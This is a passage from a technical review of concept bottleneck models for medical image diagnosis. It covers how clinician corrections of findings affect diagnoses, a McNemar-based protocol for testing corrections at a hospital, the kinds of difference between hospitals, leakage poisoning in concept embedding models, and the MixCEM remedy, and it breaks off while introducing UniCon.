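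A similar shortcut worked on the fully trained models. Multiplying the unpenalised models' responses by a single number, typically about 0.13, reduced the worst harm as much as the penalty did. These scaled models also had lower log loss than the penalised ones before, during and after correction. Making a model respond about an eighth as strongly does not improve its use of corrections, even though it lowers the worst harm.

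But the penalty does more than shrink the response. With the penalty, 45% of the correction orders had a harmful state, compared with 61% for the scaled models. In the experiment with identical starts, the averages matched, but when each concept had its own scaling factor, 12% of individual corrections helped under one kind of model and hurt under the other.

The penalty clearly raised log loss at its original weight of 100. At a weight of 3, it achieved 28% of the harm reduction without a detectable change in log loss after partial corrections.

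Lai and colleagues suggest that the gain was lost because the penalty counts every image on which a correction raises the loss, even if the same correction helps on average. In the penalised models, 83% of the remaining penalty on the training images came from corrections that lowered the average loss. A model can avoid that penalty by responding less to corrections, but then it also benefits less from them. When the researchers instead trained on ordinary log loss after random partial corrections, the partly corrected predictions improved by 0.005 to 0.007, but harm did not fall.

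### A test a hospital could run

A hospital can test corrections on its own cases without knowing how the model was trained. It needs patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by pathology or follow-up and who were not in the training data. Each patient should count once, even if they have several images.

1. Run the model and save its predicted probability and diagnosis, using a cut-off fixed in advance.
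2. Have a radiologist who doesn't know the true diagnosis correct the findings, with the time and the interface that would be available in practice.
3. Run the diagnosis head again and save the new result.
4. Count the rescued cases, which went from wrong to right, and the spoiled cases, which went from right to wrong.

Statisticians compare these two counts with McNemar's test. Cases in which the diagnosis stayed right or stayed wrong drop out, because they don't show whether editing helps or hurts. With $r$ rescued and $s$ spoiled cases, the test statistic is

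$$z = \frac{r - s}{\sqrt{r + s}}.$$

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The number of cases needed depends on both rates. Let $p_r$ be the expected share of rescued cases and $p_s$ the share of spoiled ones. The protocol for a dental trial, *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, gives the standard formula:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_r + p_s} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_r + p_s - (p_r - p_s)^2}\right)^2}{(p_r - p_s)^2}.$$

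For a 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if it is real, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. If edits rescue 6% of diagnoses and spoil 2%, then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times \sqrt{0.08} + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.0784})^2}{0.04^2} = \frac{0.790^2}{0.0016} \approx 390.$$

Among 390 cases, the hospital would expect about 23 rescued and 8 spoiled diagnoses. Those exact counts would give $z = 15/\sqrt{31} = 2.69$ and a p-value of 0.007.

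For small counts, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a variant called the mid-p test, which never exceeded the 5% false-alarm rate in the 9,595 scenarios tested. The traditional exact test is too cautious, so it needs more cases to detect the same difference. In this example, the mid-p value is also 0.007, while the exact test gives 0.011.

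The required number of cases depends heavily on the rates. If edits spoiled 4% of diagnoses instead of 2%, the hospital would need about 1,960 cases. With the rates from the Private250 selection test, it would need about 480 cases for the models selected for low log loss and about 1,380 for those selected for low harm. Testing a model that responds weakly to corrections therefore takes more cases.

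A pilot can supply the rates if it is large enough. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison of AI systems in intensive care, based its sample size on a pilot of 30 cases. One model was right and the other wrong in seven of those cases, and the reverse happened in four. Those counts imply a difference in accuracy of 10 percentage points, but the paper gives accuracies of 72% and 54%, which differ by 18. A hospital can catch this kind of mistake by checking that the rescued share minus the spoiled share equals the change in accuracy.

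The test gives a rescued cancer and a rescued benign lump equal weight, so the hospital should also count cancers and benign lumps separately. About a third of the patients in BUS-BRA had cancer. At that rate, 390 cases would include about 125 cancers. Perhaps seven or eight of those would be rescued and two or three spoiled, which is too few for a reliable answer. At the same rates, the hospital would need about 1,200 cases in total to test the cancers alone.

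The hospital can also use the saved probabilities to calculate harm, useful gain and log loss before and after correction. It should compare the corrected model with a simple score based only on the radiologist's findings. If the simple score does as well, the model's reading of the image adds little.

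## What differs between hospitals, and which differences an edit can repair

An edit replaces the encoder's output and leaves the diagnosis head unchanged. When a model does badly at a new hospital, edits can help only if the errors come from the encoder. Differences between hospitals, or site shift, fall into four kinds, which affect different parts of the model.

| What differs at the new hospital | What goes wrong | What correct edits achieve |
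|---|---|---|
| Image appearance (scanner, stain, protocol) | The encoder misreads findings | They repair each finding that the clinician corrects |
| How people define and label a finding | The head gives the finding its old meaning | They help if the clinician follows the training hospital's definition |
| How common the disease is, and how findings relate to it | The head gives a wrong probability for correct findings | They leave this error in place |
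| Which findings people record | The model lacks a finding, or uses one that nobody records | They help only with findings on the model's list |

Real hospitals usually differ in several of these ways at once, so it is hard to say which one caused a drop in performance.

### Scanners, stains and protocols

In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained concept bottleneck models to sort white blood cells into five types, then tested them on two outside collections with different stains and imaging devices. The table gives the accuracy for two kinds of encoder.

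| Encoder | Training collection | First outside collection | Second outside collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 99.7% | 84.1% | 75.1% |
| ResNet34 | 99.8% | 80.3% | 37.4% |

The two encoders differ noticeably only when the images change. One of the 11 concepts is the colour of the cytoplasm, the material around the cell's nucleus. The cytoplasm is mostly blue in the training images but pink in the second outside collection.

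The collections are real, but no clinician corrected any concepts. If the encoder misses that a cell has no granules, a specialist can enter this, and the head receives the same input as it would have at the hospital where it was trained. Colour is harder to correct because an accurate entry of "pink" describes the stain as well as the cell, and the head learned to interpret colours under a different stain. Edits can fully repair a change in appearance only for findings whose true value doesn't depend on the equipment.

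An eye-scan system shows that a head can remain usable when the encoder fails. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) describe the system in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, using three-dimensional retinal scans from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its first network turns a scan into a map that assigns each point to one of 15 classes, mostly types of healthy or diseased tissue. A second network uses only this map to recommend how urgently the patient needs a specialist. The design resembles a concept bottleneck model, with a tissue map in place of a list of findings.

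| Scanner | Hand-labelled scans used to train the first network | Wrong referral recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 877 from the original scanner | 55 of 997 (5.5%) |
| Second make | The same 877 | 54 of 116 (46.6%) |
| Second make | The same 877 and 152 from the second make | 4 of 116 (3.4%) |

The first network wrongly identified extra layers of the retina in the new scans because they looked different from those it was trained on. Retraining it solved the problem without any change to the second network, which had been trained on 14,884 scans. In a smaller test with a third make of scanner, retraining with only six labelled scans reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

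This is good evidence that a head can keep working on a new scanner if it receives correct input. But all the scanners belonged to the same hospital group, so the patients and the referral rules hardly changed. Clinicians also made no edits in the test. Redrawing a tissue map by hand would take much longer than changing one finding. It would also fix only one scan, whereas retraining fixes all later ones.

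Chest X-rays show how much images can differ between hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to identify which of four public collections an X-ray came from. The collections were from Boston, Stanford, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital in Spain. The network was right about 98% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It could have used text markers or differences in scanner hardware or image processing, none of which are signs of disease.

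They also trained seven kinds of network to predict findings such as pneumonia, which is an encoder's job. One network trained on the Boston X-rays had an average AUROC of 0.879 in Boston and 0.501 at Stanford, which is no better than guessing. A difference in how common the findings are would not by itself lower AUROC, and the same software extracted the labels from the reports at both hospitals, so differences in the images or the patients are more likely causes.

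The individual figures are unstable, though. Moving from Boston to Spain gave an AUROC between 0.485 and 0.860, depending on the kind of network, and the researchers used only one random starting point. If the true figure is near 0.5, a radiologist could still repair the findings, but would have to read every X-ray from scratch.

Differences in patient age can also affect the encoder. A network trained and tested on the Stanford X-rays had an AUROC of 0.883 for patients aged 40 to 64 and 0.597 for those under 40. A hospital with younger patients might therefore get worse predictions even with the same scanner.

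### The same word for different findings

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, earlier trained networks on the same four collections and attributed poor performance across hospitals more to the labels than to the images. Their networks recognised an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs fairly well at other hospitals. They did worst on "infiltration", where their predictions were reversed between the NIH and Spanish collections.

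They argued that the images weren't the problem, because more than half of the findings transferred well. This isn't conclusive, since a different scanner could hide a faint shadow and still show an enlarged heart clearly. However, poor images should push AUROC towards 0.5 and can't easily explain a reversed ranking, so the labels are the better explanation, at least for infiltration.

More than one team has labelled some of the NIH X-rays, so their labels can be compared directly. For pneumonia, the F1 score between the NIH labels and a later set was only 10%. Part of the disagreement comes from naming, because the later radiologists marked any lung opacity (an unusually white area), and Cohen and colleagues counted those marks as pneumonia too. When two teams both labelled opacity, the F1 score was 73%. Cohen and colleagues suggested naming each prediction after its source, such as "NIH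 pneumonia".

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) measured the disagreement within a single hospital, where differences in scanners and patients can't explain it. Two radiologists in Cambridge labelled 650 chest X-rays without seeing the reports, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists separately labelled the reports without seeing the X-rays.

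Of the 794 findings that the image labels marked as present, the report labels marked 469 (59%) as absent. Of the 618 that the report labels marked as present, the image labels marked 245 (40%) as absent. For consolidation (air spaces in the lung filled with something such as pus or fluid), Cohen's kappa between the image and report labels was about 0.22. The two radiologists agreed almost perfectly on which reports described consolidation (0.94), so the wording of the reports didn't cause the mismatch.

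The senior radiologist's explanation was that people who write reports know the patient's history. They may write "consolidation" for a patient with a fever, where someone who sees only the X-ray would choose the broader term "opacity". Even within the same reports, labels from the "findings" and "impression" sections had an average kappa of just 0.31 in a set of Boston X-rays.

A change of labels can also look like a change in the model. The networks that Fytas and colleagues tested averaged an AUROC of 0.77 for consolidation when scored against the image labels and 0.71 when scored against the report labels. A hospital could see a drop of this size without any change in its images or patients.

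An edit can therefore be right by one standard and wrong by another. A head trained on report labels learned what "consolidation" implies when the report's writer knew the patient's history. A radiologist who corrects the finding from the image alone uses the same word for a different finding. The radiologist could follow the training hospital's definition instead, but only if someone wrote it down.

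The 2025 revision of BI-RADS merged "combined" into "shadowing", which could cause the same problem in breast ultrasound. A head with separate weights for the two terms would apply the wrong weight to findings formerly called "combined". Bunnell and colleagues' model avoids this because its yes-or-no coding treats both terms as suspicious.

Errors in extracting labels from reports add to the confusion. Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists review 120 X-rays from Boston and 120 from Stanford. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the Boston labels, and with 49% and 50% of the Stanford labels. The researchers chose equal numbers of X-rays for each of six labels, so these percentages are not agreement rates for the whole collections. They also renamed "lung lesion" as "lung cancer", which probably explains some of the disagreement.

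But in 64 of the 70 disputed Stanford cases, the original report agreed with a radiologist rather than the label. In one, the software labelled an X-ray as pneumonia although the report said there was no sign of it. A head that learns from such labels will tend to give pneumonia too little weight, because many of the patients labelled with pneumonia didn't have it. Accurate edits would then change the diagnosis too little.

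Hospitals can also differ when they share definitions. Lai and colleagues used two public ultrasound collections labeled under the same rules. Average-case models trained and tested within a single collection had an AUROC of 0.869 on BUSI647 and 0.714 on BUS-BRA. Duplicate images in BUSI may have inflated the first figure, but the cases in the two collections may also differ in difficulty.

### When the disease is less common

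Suppose a radiologist has corrected every finding for a breast lump, and the head gives a 0.77 probability of cancer. The head was trained at a hospital where 40% of lumps were malignant. At the new hospital, only 10% are, but each combination of findings is as common among malignant lumps as it was at the first hospital, and the same is true among benign lumps.

The right probability is easiest to calculate with odds, which divide the probability of cancer by the probability of no cancer.

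1. The head's probability corresponds to odds of 0.77 / 0.23 = 3.35.
2. At the training hospital, the odds before anyone looked at the findings were 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67.
3. The findings therefore multiplied the odds by 3.35 / 0.67, or about 5. This factor is the likelihood ratio, and it means that these findings are about five times as common among cancers as among benign lumps.
4. At the new hospital, the starting odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives about 0.56.
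5. Odds of 0.56 correspond to a probability of 0.56 / 1.56 = 0.36.

In one line, with $\pi$ for the share of malignant lumps at each hospital,

$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{head}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})} = 3.35 \times \frac{0.111}{0.667} = 0.56.$$

The head's probability is more than twice what it should be, although every finding is correct. In a linear head, the error is in the bias, which is too high by ln 6 (about 1.8) and doesn't change when the findings are edited.

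A correct edit can make the probability less accurate. Suppose the encoder missed a spiculated margin and the head gave 0.31, which was close to the right answer of 0.36 because the missed finding happened to offset the excessive bias. When the radiologist corrects the finding, the probability rises to 0.77.

This problem doesn't change AUROC, because every patient's logit is too high by the same amount. To detect it, a hospital could have a radiologist correct all the findings for patients with a confirmed diagnosis, then check the lumps to which the head assigns a probability of malignancy near 0.77. If only about 36% of them are malignant, the head is wrong for these patients.

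The same arithmetic applies to any test. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a heart test that detects 80% of cases and gives a false alarm for 12.5% of healthy people. When 20% of the people tested have the disease, 62% of positive results are correct. If only 5% had it, the same calculation would give 25%.

Differences of this size do occur between hospitals. In the X-rays that Cohen and colleagues used, 0.16% of those from Spain were labelled as showing a collapsed lung, compared with 1.6% of those from Boston. Labelling habits may account for some of this tenfold difference.

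### When a finding is weaker evidence

Changing the bias is enough only if the findings relate to the disease as they did before. Suppose shadowing appears in 40% of cancers and 10% of benign lumps at the training hospital, so seeing it multiplies the odds of cancer by 4. The new hospital treats many women with scars from earlier surgery, which can also cast shadows. If shadowing appears there in 30% of benign lumps and still in 40% of cancers, it multiplies the odds by only 1.3. A radiologist who correctly enters "shadowing" will raise the model's probability of cancer too much.

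Researchers call a change in how inputs relate to the outcome concept shift, although "concept" here doesn't mean a named finding. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) defines it as

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid \mathbf{x}) \neq p_{\text{test}}(y \mid \mathbf{x}),$$

and distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which the inputs themselves become more or less common. For a diagnosis head, the inputs are the findings. If spiculated margins are simply more common at the new hospital and imply the same risk as before, the head is still right and edits work as usual. If they imply a different risk, somebody has to change the head.

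The head can also fail because it receives information besides the named findings. What it learns from this leakage on one hospital's images may be misleading on another's.

### Findings that only some hospitals record

Hospitals and research teams don't all record the same findings. Only seven of the 18 chest X-ray findings listed by Cohen and colleagues appear in all four large collections. For example, the Boston and Stanford labels omit emphysema and nodules, and the NIH labels omit fractures.

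If the new hospital records a finding that the model lacks, a radiologist has nowhere to enter it. A concept set that was good enough at the training hospital can therefore be incomplete at the new one. For example, a hospital where many patients have emphysema may need that finding, even if the training hospital did not. De Fauw and colleagues mention that their tissue map, similarly, may not contain everything needed for diagnoses outside their referral clinic.

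The reverse problem occurs when the model uses a finding that the new hospital doesn't record. A radiologist can still judge the finding from the image, so this case is easier to repair. But software that fills in corrections from existing records may treat "not recorded" as "absent" and overwrite a correct prediction.

Some models also have outputs for findings they never learned. Fytas and colleagues tested three networks whose training labels did not include lung opacity, and the networks' predictions for it were uninformative. If a radiologist corrects such an output, the description becomes accurate, but a head that never learned from that finding can't use the correction properly.

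Researchers often merge labels when the lists don't match. To compare the four collections, Rafferty and Rajan combined "mass" and "nodule" from the NIH labels, matched them with "lung lesion" from Boston and Stanford, and called the result "lung cancer". They left out "infiltration" because it was too broad. Merging gives every hospital the same list, but the radiologists may still have meant different things by the original labels.

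### How often researchers test models elsewhere

Testing a model on data from outside its training source is called external validation. Recent reviews give very different figures for how common it is.

*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest share of studies with external validation, 69 of 91 brain and spine imaging studies from 2025 (76%). However, its search required a term such as "external validation", "generalizability" or "bias", which favours studies that took the problem seriously. *Artificial intelligence in spine care* puts the share at 53%, often with worse results than at the hospital where the model was developed.

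Other reviews found much less external validation. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* (Atitallah, Ayena and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies and found mostly single-centre work, with limited external validation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found it in 40 of 213 studies (19%), and most of those 40 used another public benchmark, sometimes a different edition of the one used for training. Tests on patients from several independent hospitals were rare. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reviewed 61 studies of AI meant to explain its output to dentists and found external validation in only two (3%).

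Few studies allow a careful comparison between an AI's performance at its home hospital and its performance elsewhere. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found only six studies from 2022 to 2025 that met its criteria and reported tests in both settings, and all six used past cases.

External validation can also miss a head that is wrong for the new patients. The error in the breast lump example appears only if researchers check calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match how often patients have the disease. Of the 91 studies that Sulaimanov and colleagues reviewed, 28 reported calibration, and only 21 checked it on outside patients.

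## When the image comes from a different source, corrections can lose their effect

In some of the most accurate concept models, correcting the findings can fail to fix the diagnosis when images come from a new scanner. This ought to be the easiest difference between hospitals to repair, because a radiologist can enter whatever findings the encoder misreads. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) used a program to correct every concept on unfamiliar images, and several models were still wrong far more often than on familiar ones. The diagnosis head also received other information from the image, which caused these errors, a problem the paper calls leakage poisoning.

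The researchers mention a noisy but readable X-ray as a case where corrections ought to help, but their experiments used photographs of birds, animals, faces and objects such as cars and aeroplanes, and pictures of digits. No clinicians took part, and none of the data came from hospitals.

### Findings stored as vectors

The simplest bottleneck models store each finding as one number. A concept embedding model (CEM), the design introduced in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), stores it as a vector, which is a list of numbers (16 or 32 in the 2025 experiments). From each image $x$, the encoder computes one vector for "present", $\mathbf{c}_i^{+}(x)$, and one for "absent", $\mathbf{c}_i^{-}(x)$. It also predicts the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that finding $i$ is present, and uses it to blend the two vectors:

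$$\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\mathbf{c}_i^{+}(x) + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\mathbf{c}_i^{-}(x).$$

If a radiologist marks the finding as present, the software sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 and the head receives $\mathbf{c}_i^{+}(x)$. That vector still depends on the image, so it can contain details that none of the named findings cover. This is a form of leakage, and it helps when the concept set is incomplete. In the 2022 tests, CEMs also responded strongly to corrections and handled wrong ones better than other models did.

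Suppose an ultrasound model stores "spiculated margin" as two numbers. The first is 1 for a spiculated margin and 0 otherwise. The second, $t$, describes the image's texture, which helped predict cancer at the training hospital. The head computes the logit as −1 + 2.5 × (first number) + 2$t$. A radiologist scans the same lump on two machines and marks the margin as spiculated both times.

| Model and scanner | Texture value $t$ | Logit after correction | Probability of cancer |
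|---|---|---|---|
| No texture value, either scanner | None | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| With texture value, familiar scanner | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| With texture value, new scanner | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The correction also raises the logit on the new scanner, but the texture value outweighs it. The radiologist can't change the texture value and may not know it exists.

### The same birds with added noise

To test for this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added "salt and pepper" noise to their test photographs, which changes up to 10% of the colour values in an image to their minimum or maximum. They trained models to identify 200 bird species from an incomplete set of 22 concepts. A program then corrected the concepts in random order, with related ones, such as the possible bill shapes, corrected together. The table shows the accuracy before any corrections and after all of them, averaged over three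 training runs.

| Model | Image information left after full correction | Original photos, before | Original photos, after | Noisy photos, before | Noisy photos, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | None | 56.5% | 79.6% | 5.4% | 79.6% |
| ProbCBM | None | 60.6% | 87.8% | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Hybrid model | Side channel | 72.1% | 87.5% | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| CEM | Detail in the vectors | 74.4% | 92.1% | 6.8% | 44.6% |
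| IntCEM | Detail in the vectors | 72.6% | 96.1% | 8.0% | 78.0% |

The strict bottleneck passes only one number per concept to the head. ProbCBM uses vectors, but a correction replaces the concept's vector with a fixed one learned in training. IntCEM is a CEM with extra training on corrections.

Every model is nearly useless on the noisy photographs before corrections. After corrections, the strict bottleneck is exactly as accurate as it is on the original photographs, while the CEM is right less than half as often.

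The design guarantees the exact match. Both test sets show the same birds, so once the program has corrected every concept, the head of a strict bottleneck receives the same input for the noisy photograph as for the original. But a second hospital has different patients, and the same findings may imply different risks there, so a strict bottleneck could lose accuracy even if radiologists corrected every finding.

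The researchers also plotted the inputs to the CEM's head as points on a plane. The noisy and the original photographs formed separate groups and stayed separate after the program had corrected every concept. This fits the explanation that image detail persists after a correction, although such plots greatly simplify the data.

The problem can occur even when the concepts are complete. In another test, the models identified 50 animal species from 85 concepts. Every photograph of a species had the same concept labels, and those labels were enough to identify the species. With all 85 concepts corrected, the CEM was right 98.9% of the time on the original photographs but only 44.8% on the noisy ones.

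The damage also varies between designs. A residual post-hoc bottleneck, which has a side channel, reached 76.0% on noisy animal photographs after the program corrected all nine concepts of an incomplete set, while the CEM reached 35.5%. But the same design reached only 18.4% on noisy bird photographs with 22 concepts. A developer can't tell how much effect corrections will lose just from knowing that a model has a side channel.

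### Accuracy on familiar images against safety on unfamiliar ones

These results suggest that image information that survives a correction makes a model with an incomplete concept set more accurate, but can cause the head to make errors when the image comes from an unfamiliar source. On the original bird photographs, the strict bottleneck was 18 percentage points less accurate than the CEM before corrections and 12.5 points less accurate after them. On the noisy photographs, the strict bottleneck was 35 points more accurate than the CEM after corrections.

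Even with a strict bottleneck, correcting all nine concepts lowered accuracy on the *original* animal photographs from 76.3% to 69.6%. The uncorrected values probably contained leaked information about the animal, which the corrections removed.

The trade-off also limits the case for benign leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga defines benign leakage by how much information the side channel and the findings contain on average over a set of images. A different scanner changes the images, so a side channel that meets both his conditions at one hospital may fail them at another. In his 2026 paper, he acknowledges that leakage may severely weaken corrections when the images change, but he focuses on other objections.

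### A minimum standard for corrected models

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard, which they call bounded intervenability. Suppose somebody has corrected a set of concepts $S$, and $c_S$ stands for their true values. The model should then satisfy

$$\text{accuracy after correcting } S \;\geq\; \text{accuracy of the best classifier that sees only } c_S,$$

for every choice of $S$ and whatever the source of the images. Statisticians call the classifier on the right a Bayes classifier. In a hospital, it would correspond to the best possible score based only on the findings the radiologist has checked. If the corrected model does worse than that, the radiologist would be better off entering the findings into the simple score and ignoring the model.

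The researchers could not train a separate classifier for every possible set of concepts, so they trained one small neural network on the true concepts, replacing random entries with 0.5 to mean "unknown". Its accuracy approximates the bound and was 87.6% with all 22 bird concepts known. On the noisy photographs, the CEM, the IntCEM and the strict bottleneck fell short of that accuracy, and ProbCBM just reached it.

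The bound is strict when a clinician corrects every concept but very lenient when they correct few. With none corrected, a model only has to match a classifier that has no information about the image, which for 200 bird species means about 0.5% accuracy. A model can therefore meet the bound while its uncorrected diagnoses are useless. The experiments also changed only the images, not the relationship between findings and diagnoses. If shadowing implied a lower cancer risk at the new hospital, a classifier based on the old relationship would no longer give the right bound.

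### How MixCEM limits the image detail

The paper's remedy, MixCEM, is a model that keeps the image detail when the encoder's prediction of a concept has high certainty and removes most of it when certainty is low. The researchers chose this signal because certainty was clearly lower on noisy photographs. MixCEM processes an image in five steps.

1. For each concept, it takes two fixed vectors from training, $\bar{\mathbf{c}}_i^{+}$ for "present" and $\bar{\mathbf{c}}_i^{-}$ for "absent". These are the same for every image.
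2. It computes an image-specific addition to each vector, $\mathbf{r}_i^{+}(x)$ and $\mathbf{r}_i^{-}(x)$.
3. It predicts the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present.
4. It scales the additions according to the uncertainty of that prediction and adds them to the fixed vectors:

$$\mathbf{c}_i^{\pm} = \bar{\mathbf{c}}_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\,\mathbf{r}_i^{\pm}(x).$$

5. It blends the "present" and "absent" vectors using $\hat{p}_i$, as a CEM does, and passes the result to the head.

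$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy is 0 when the encoder gives a finding a probability of 0 or 1, and it is 1 when the probability is 0.5. At a probability of 0.95, the entropy is 0.29 and MixCEM keeps 71% of the image-specific part. At a probability of 0.6, the entropy is 0.97 and MixCEM keeps 3%.

A correction changes the blend in step 5, but the scaling in step 4 still uses the encoder's own probability. If it used the corrected value instead, a value of 0 or 1 would have zero entropy and restore the image detail at full strength.

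The next table applies this to the spiculated margin from before. The fixed part of its vector is (1, 0) and the image-specific part is (0, $t$). The radiologist has again marked the margin as spiculated.

| Scanner | Encoder's probability | Image detail kept | Probability of cancer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.95 | 71% | 0.87 |
| New, encoder unsure | 0.60 | 3% | 0.80 |
| New, encoder confident but wrong | 0.05 | 71% | 0.35 |

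In the second row, MixCEM removes nearly all of the misleading texture value, and the probability is 0.80, compared with 0.18 for the CEM. In the third row, the encoder predicts with high confidence that the margin is not spiculated. MixCEM therefore keeps most of the texture value, so the radiologist's correct edit doesn't raise the probability above 0.5.

This weakness could matter in hospitals, because an encoder might be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar stain or scanner. The researchers use Platt scaling, which adjusts the encoder's confidence after training to match how often it is right. But they fit this adjustment on validation images from the training source, so it may not hold for images from other sources.

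### Training the fixed vectors

The head also has to work well when little image detail is left. MixCEM's training goal therefore has three terms:

$$L = L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda_c L_C + \lambda_p L_Y\big(f(\bar{\mathbf{c}}),\, y\big).$$

The first two terms are the usual errors on the diagnosis and the concepts. In the third, $\bar{\mathbf{c}}$ contains only fixed vectors, chosen according to the true concepts. $L_{\text{int}}$ also measures the error after full correction, but it leaves the side channel in place, whereas this term removes the image-specific part.

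During training, the software also randomly sets some image-specific parts to zero and replaces a quarter of the concept predictions with the true values. To make a prediction, the finished model averages 50 versions with different parts removed.

The third term appears to be essential. In a smaller experiment with a quarter of the bird training data, corrections helped less on both original and noisy photographs when this term had little weight. The share of image-specific parts that training removed made little difference, as long as some remained.

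### Results, and where MixCEM falls short

The table gives the accuracy on noisy photographs after the program had corrected every concept.

| Task | Strict bottleneck | CEM | IntCEM | MixCEM | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 98.0% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 79.6% | 44.6% | 78.0% | 90.4% | 87.6% |
| Animals, 85 concepts | 99.5% | 44.8% | 64.7% | 100% | 100% |
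| Animals, 9 concepts | 69.6% | 35.5% | 42.1% | 83.7% | 76.4% |

MixCEM did best on all four tasks. With incomplete concepts, it exceeded the lower bound, so some of the image detail it kept was still useful. But on the noisy birds with 22 concepts, ProbCBM reached 87.8%, only 2.6 points less than MixCEM, just by using fixed vectors after a correction. MixCEM had a larger advantage on the original photographs, where its accuracy was 74.6% before corrections and 96.6% after them, compared with 60.6% and 87.8% for ProbCBM.

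After full correction, MixCEM was still less accurate on the noisy photographs than on the originals, by 6 points for birds with 22 concepts and 15 points for animals with nine.

MixCEM also fell below the lower bound on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and, for part of the correction process, on CelebA, a collection of celebrities' faces. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame unreliable concept labels. Software labelled the CIFAR-10 concepts by matching images to words, and people labelled the faces using subjective judgement. If unreliable labels are the cause, medicine may have the same problem, because its labels also come from software or from judgements on which experts disagree.

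The researchers also shrank the photographs to 25% of their size. When they corrected every concept on these images, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than the CEM and IntCEM. It also did better on blurred, rotated and rescaled photographs.

Another experiment comes closer to a real change of source. The models learned to decide whether the sum of 11 handwritten digits exceeded a threshold, with only five of the digits available as concepts. The researchers then tested them on photographs of house numbers. After full correction, MixCEM's AUROC was about 0.31 higher than the CEM's, 0.07 higher than IntCEM's and 0.03 higher than ProbCBM's. The large lead over the CEM is weak evidence of poisoning, because the researchers had trouble getting the CEM to work well on this task.

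They also repeated the test with swapped backgrounds from the original bottleneck paper. With an incomplete concept set, MixCEM scored more than 10 points higher than IntCEM after full correction. But with a complete set and no corrections, ProbCBM, the strict bottleneck and the hybrid model handled the new backgrounds better than MixCEM.

MixCEM also can't help much when the clinician can't judge a finding. If the new images are too poor to show whether a margin is spiculated, nobody can correct that finding, and some misleading detail may still reach the head.

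*V-CEM* (2025) describes a stricter remedy, in which a correction completely removes a vector's dependence on the image. This avoids the problem of the confidently wrong encoder, at least for corrected findings. But if a radiologist corrected every finding, the head would have only the findings to work with, and an incomplete set would limit how accurate the diagnosis could be.

### Indirect evidence from medical images

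Some medical studies have tested or discussed corrections on unfamiliar images, but they don't isolate leakage poisoning. He and colleagues, who tested blood cell models on outside collections, write that corrections fail to improve performance consistently on unfamiliar medical images. But the models they describe have a single value per concept and a linear head, so image detail left in a vector is unlikely to explain the failure.

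*Beyond Explanation* reports better accuracy and F1 scores after interventions on a second, more difficult set of ovarian ultrasound scans. The researchers trained the model on 361 scans from the Mayo Clinic and used another 644 scans as an unfamiliar validation set. But the scores improved after the researchers had trained the model further.

The ultrasound experiment by Lai and colleagues is more informative, because their models store each descriptor value as 16 numbers that depend on the image, much like a CEM. Simulated corrections still lowered these models' average log loss on collections from other sources, so the corrections kept some, though perhaps not all, of their effect. The program never corrected all six descriptors at once in that test, and the published comparison includes no model that received the same corrections without the image detail.

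## Methods for making corrections carry over to another hospital

Several research groups have adapted medical concept models to images from new sources, but most measured only whether the diagnoses improved. Those results don't show whether corrections carry over, because a change that makes a model more accurate at a new hospital can also make it respond worse to edits. The simulated test on three ultrasound collections is still the most detailed medical evidence on corrections outside the training source, and researchers have tried MixCEM only on non-medical pictures. No clinician made the corrections scored in the studies below.

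### One codebook for different lists of findings

Dermatologists describe different findings depending on how they photograph a lesion. A dermoscope, a lighted magnifier, shows fine structures such as streaks or a pigment network, while an ordinary clinical photograph shows larger features such as a plaque or a crust. A model trained on one list of findings has no entries for those on the other. *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* describes UniCon, a system that combines both lists in one codebook.

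The codebook has an entry for every state of every finding, such as "pigment network: atypical". UniCon builds and uses it as follows.

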